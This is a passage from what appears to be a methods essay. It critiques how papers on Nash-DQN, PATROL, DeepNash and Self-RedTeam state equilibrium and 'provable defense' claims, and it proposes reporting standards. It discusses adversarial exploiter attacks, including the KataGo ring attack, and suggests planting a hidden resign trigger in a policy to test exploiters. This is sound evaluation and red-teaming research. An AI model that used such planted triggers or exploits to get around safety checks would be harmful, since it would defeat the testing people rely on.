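Ding and colleagues checked the exploiter by training it against exact equilibrium policies in two small random games, where it came within 0.03 and 0.08 of the best possible score. This check is too easy because many replies do equally well against an equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every reply to uniform play averages 0, so an exploiter that has learned nothing matches a best response. The games were also small enough to compute the network policies' full gaps exactly, and comparing those gaps with the exploiter's gains would have shown how much it missed.

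A more accurate summary of the video-game results would be:

> We tested six video games, each cut to 300 steps. In five of them, DQN exploiters trained for 10,000 games scored less against Nash-DQN than against any of four earlier methods. The exploiters still scored above 0 against Nash-DQN in SlimeVolley and Surround, and longer training weakened our result in Double Dunk. Other exploiters may score higher. Our convergence theorem covers only the tabular case.

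### The proof behind a "provable defense"

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a computer security conference paper, makes a stronger claim. It calls its training method a "provable defense" and says the method guarantees a minimum performance against "arbitrary adversarial policy attacks", meaning any exploiter trained against the finished policy.

PATROL keeps a pool of $K$ policies for each player. In each round, it uses PPO to train each policy against the opponent in the pool that does best against it. The theorem states that, if the learning rate is bounded and the payoff function is smooth, the result is an ε-equilibrium against all deviations, where ε is the error of a network that estimates payoffs.

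The proof shows that when training has converged, neither player can gain by switching to another policy in the pool. This is an in-class gap of 0 for a class of only $K$ policies. To extend the result to all deviations, Guo and colleagues assume that $K$ is large enough for the pool to contain a best response to each final policy, but their main experiments used $K=2$. They also tried $K=1$, where each policy has only one possible opponent, so the proof's condition for convergence holds before training starts.

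The proof also has an earlier problem. To show that training brings the policies closer to equilibrium, it uses an inequality that would hold if each player's payoff were concave in its own policy. Guo and colleagues derive a similar inequality for one small training step, then apply it to the whole distance to the equilibrium. But they claim that the theorem holds without concavity.

One of their own test games shows what can go wrong. Player 1 picks $x$ and player 2 picks $y$, both between −50 and 50, and player 1 pays player 2

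$$x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2.$$

Guo and colleagues give $(6,0)$ as the equilibrium and report that PATROL found it. Player 1 receives 108 there, but could receive 147,500 by switching to $x=-50$, so PATROL found only a local equilibrium under the printed range of $x$. That range may be a misprint, because $(6,0)$ is a true equilibrium if $x$ can't be negative. The paper also lists an equilibrium outside the permitted range for another game, which makes a misprint more plausible.

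In six larger games, Guo and colleagues trained exploiters with two published attack methods that don't use the victim's weights. The exploiters generally won less often against PATROL than against three versions of self-play, though the difference was unclear in one game. They also won less often than the opponent that PATROL had trained alongside the policy. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation of the guarantee, but the exploiters were not best responses, because a better reply already existed, as in Boxing.

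Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't promise a particular winning rate. In one game, PATROL's policy for player 1 won 24% of games against its partner, so even if the pair were an exact equilibrium, the guaranteed rate would be only 24%. They compare their guarantee to certified defences for classifiers, which also may not guarantee high accuracy. But those defences calculate a limit for the trained network itself, without assuming that training reached the right solution.

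### DeepNash and Self-RedTeam

In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) write that DeepNash "converges to an ϵ-Nash equilibrium" and is therefore robust against opponents who try to exploit it. Without a value for ϵ, this claim doesn't rule out any pair of policies. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, every pair is a 2-equilibrium.

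The proof they cite covers idealised learning in matrix games. It assumes that each stage of learning reaches its exact solution before the next one begins. DeepNash trains a network on sampled games and moves on after a fixed number of steps. Perolat and colleagues also consider it intractable to estimate best responses during training in Stratego, so they couldn't simply have measured ε along the way. They use better wording elsewhere, where they say that the agent's purpose is to learn an approximate equilibrium. The claim about convergence could read:

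> DeepNash adapts an algorithm that provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum matrix games. The proof doesn't cover the network we trained for Stratego. That network won 42 of 50 ranked matches against top human players in April 2022.

Liu and colleagues are more careful in their abstract for Self-RedTeam. They announce a "theoretical safety guarantee" but make it conditional on the game converging to a Nash equilibrium. This is consistent with their appendix, where they say the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The abstract mentions that a reward model judges the outcomes, but only the introduction makes clear that "safe" in the guarantee means safe according to that model.

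In the main text, however, they write that the "theoretical endpoint of our training procedure is a fully secure LLM". The theorem doesn't establish where training ends. The appendix describes the theorem better, as a statement about "the safety property of an equilibrium".

### What to report

To judge a convergence claim about a trained policy, a reader needs to know:

- The game and its payoff scale, including any changes to the rules. A policy that is hard to exploit for 300 steps may have weaknesses that appear later. Ding and colleagues checked this in Boxing, where Nash-DQN also did best in full-length games.
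- The deviation class, meaning what the deviating player can do and see, and whether several players can deviate together. One poker program in Lisý and Bowling's study beat an exploiter that was limited to the program's own bet sizes, but lost heavily when the exploiter could use others.
- The value of ε in the game's units and as a share of the payoff range, and whether it is a sum or an average over the players. The share makes it easier to compare games, but it can make a serious loss look tiny. If a poker player can win or lose up to 200 big blinds per hand, the 91 thousandths by which professionals beat Claudico is only about 0.02% of the range.
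- Whether the claim is about the average policy or the last one. The two rock-paper-scissors players who tied every round, for example, were at equilibrium only in their average policies.
- Whether the researchers tested the policy that people will use, with the same search and sampling settings. A program that always takes the most likely action turns the rock-paper-scissors policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) into "always rock", which raises its exploitability from 0.1 to 1. Perolat and colleagues filter out unlikely actions and clear mistakes when DeepNash plays. This probably makes it stronger, but a gap measured without the filter wouldn't apply to the filtered policy.
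- Which of the theorem's assumptions the training run violated. Otherwise readers have to compare the proof with the experiments themselves, as with PATROL's pool of two policies.
- The exploiter's architecture, access to the policy, computation, number of restarts and learning curve. If its gain was still rising when training stopped, a longer search would probably have found more. If the researchers report the best of several restarts, they should measure its gain again in fresh games.
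- Whether the exploiter can find a weakness that the researchers planted on purpose.

Researchers could plant a weakness by changing the finished policy so that it resigns after one particular sequence of moves by its opponent. They would then know that a best response wins every game. If the opponent has 20 possible moves each turn, random play produces a given three-move sequence about once in 8,000 attempts, and a longer sequence makes the test harder. The policy otherwise plays as well as before, so finding the planted weakness is a more realistic test than exploiting a weak policy.

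If the exploiter misses the planted weakness, its failure against the original policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe. An exploiter that finds the planted weakness may still miss other kinds. For instance, the ring attack on KataGo takes a long series of well-chosen moves, which may be much harder to learn than a short fixed sequence.

### Objections to stricter wording

Specialists often understand "converges to Nash" as shorthand for "uses an algorithm designed to converge to Nash", but even they can lose track of the conditions. Timbers and colleagues write that DeepStack and Libratus, another poker program that beat professionals, are "theoretically guaranteed to converge to a Nash Equilibrium". DeepStack's developers had already acknowledged that their guarantee didn't cover the version that played, and two of them, Martin Schmid and Michael Bowling, are among Timbers's co-authors.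 Readers from other fields are even less likely to supply the missing conditions, and "designed to converge" is only slightly longer.

Another objection is that exploiter tests take too much computation. The main attack on KataGo took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Ding and colleagues trained each exploiter for a fifth as many games as the policy it faced, so three exploiters per policy add 60% to the number of games. Researchers who don't have enough computation for these tests can make a narrower claim without them and release the policy for others to attack. They can also use the same method to train a policy on a smaller version of the game and compute the full gap there, although the result may not carry over to the larger game.

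Worst-case figures can mislead in deterministic games, where a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns. But this doesn't justify describing the strong program as close to equilibrium. Researchers can report the worst case along with how much effort it took to find the weakness and how widely it applies. For example, they could start games from 1,000 randomly chosen balanced openings and report how many the exploiter wins. A program with a single losing line would lose from few of these openings, while one that always resigns would lose from all of them.
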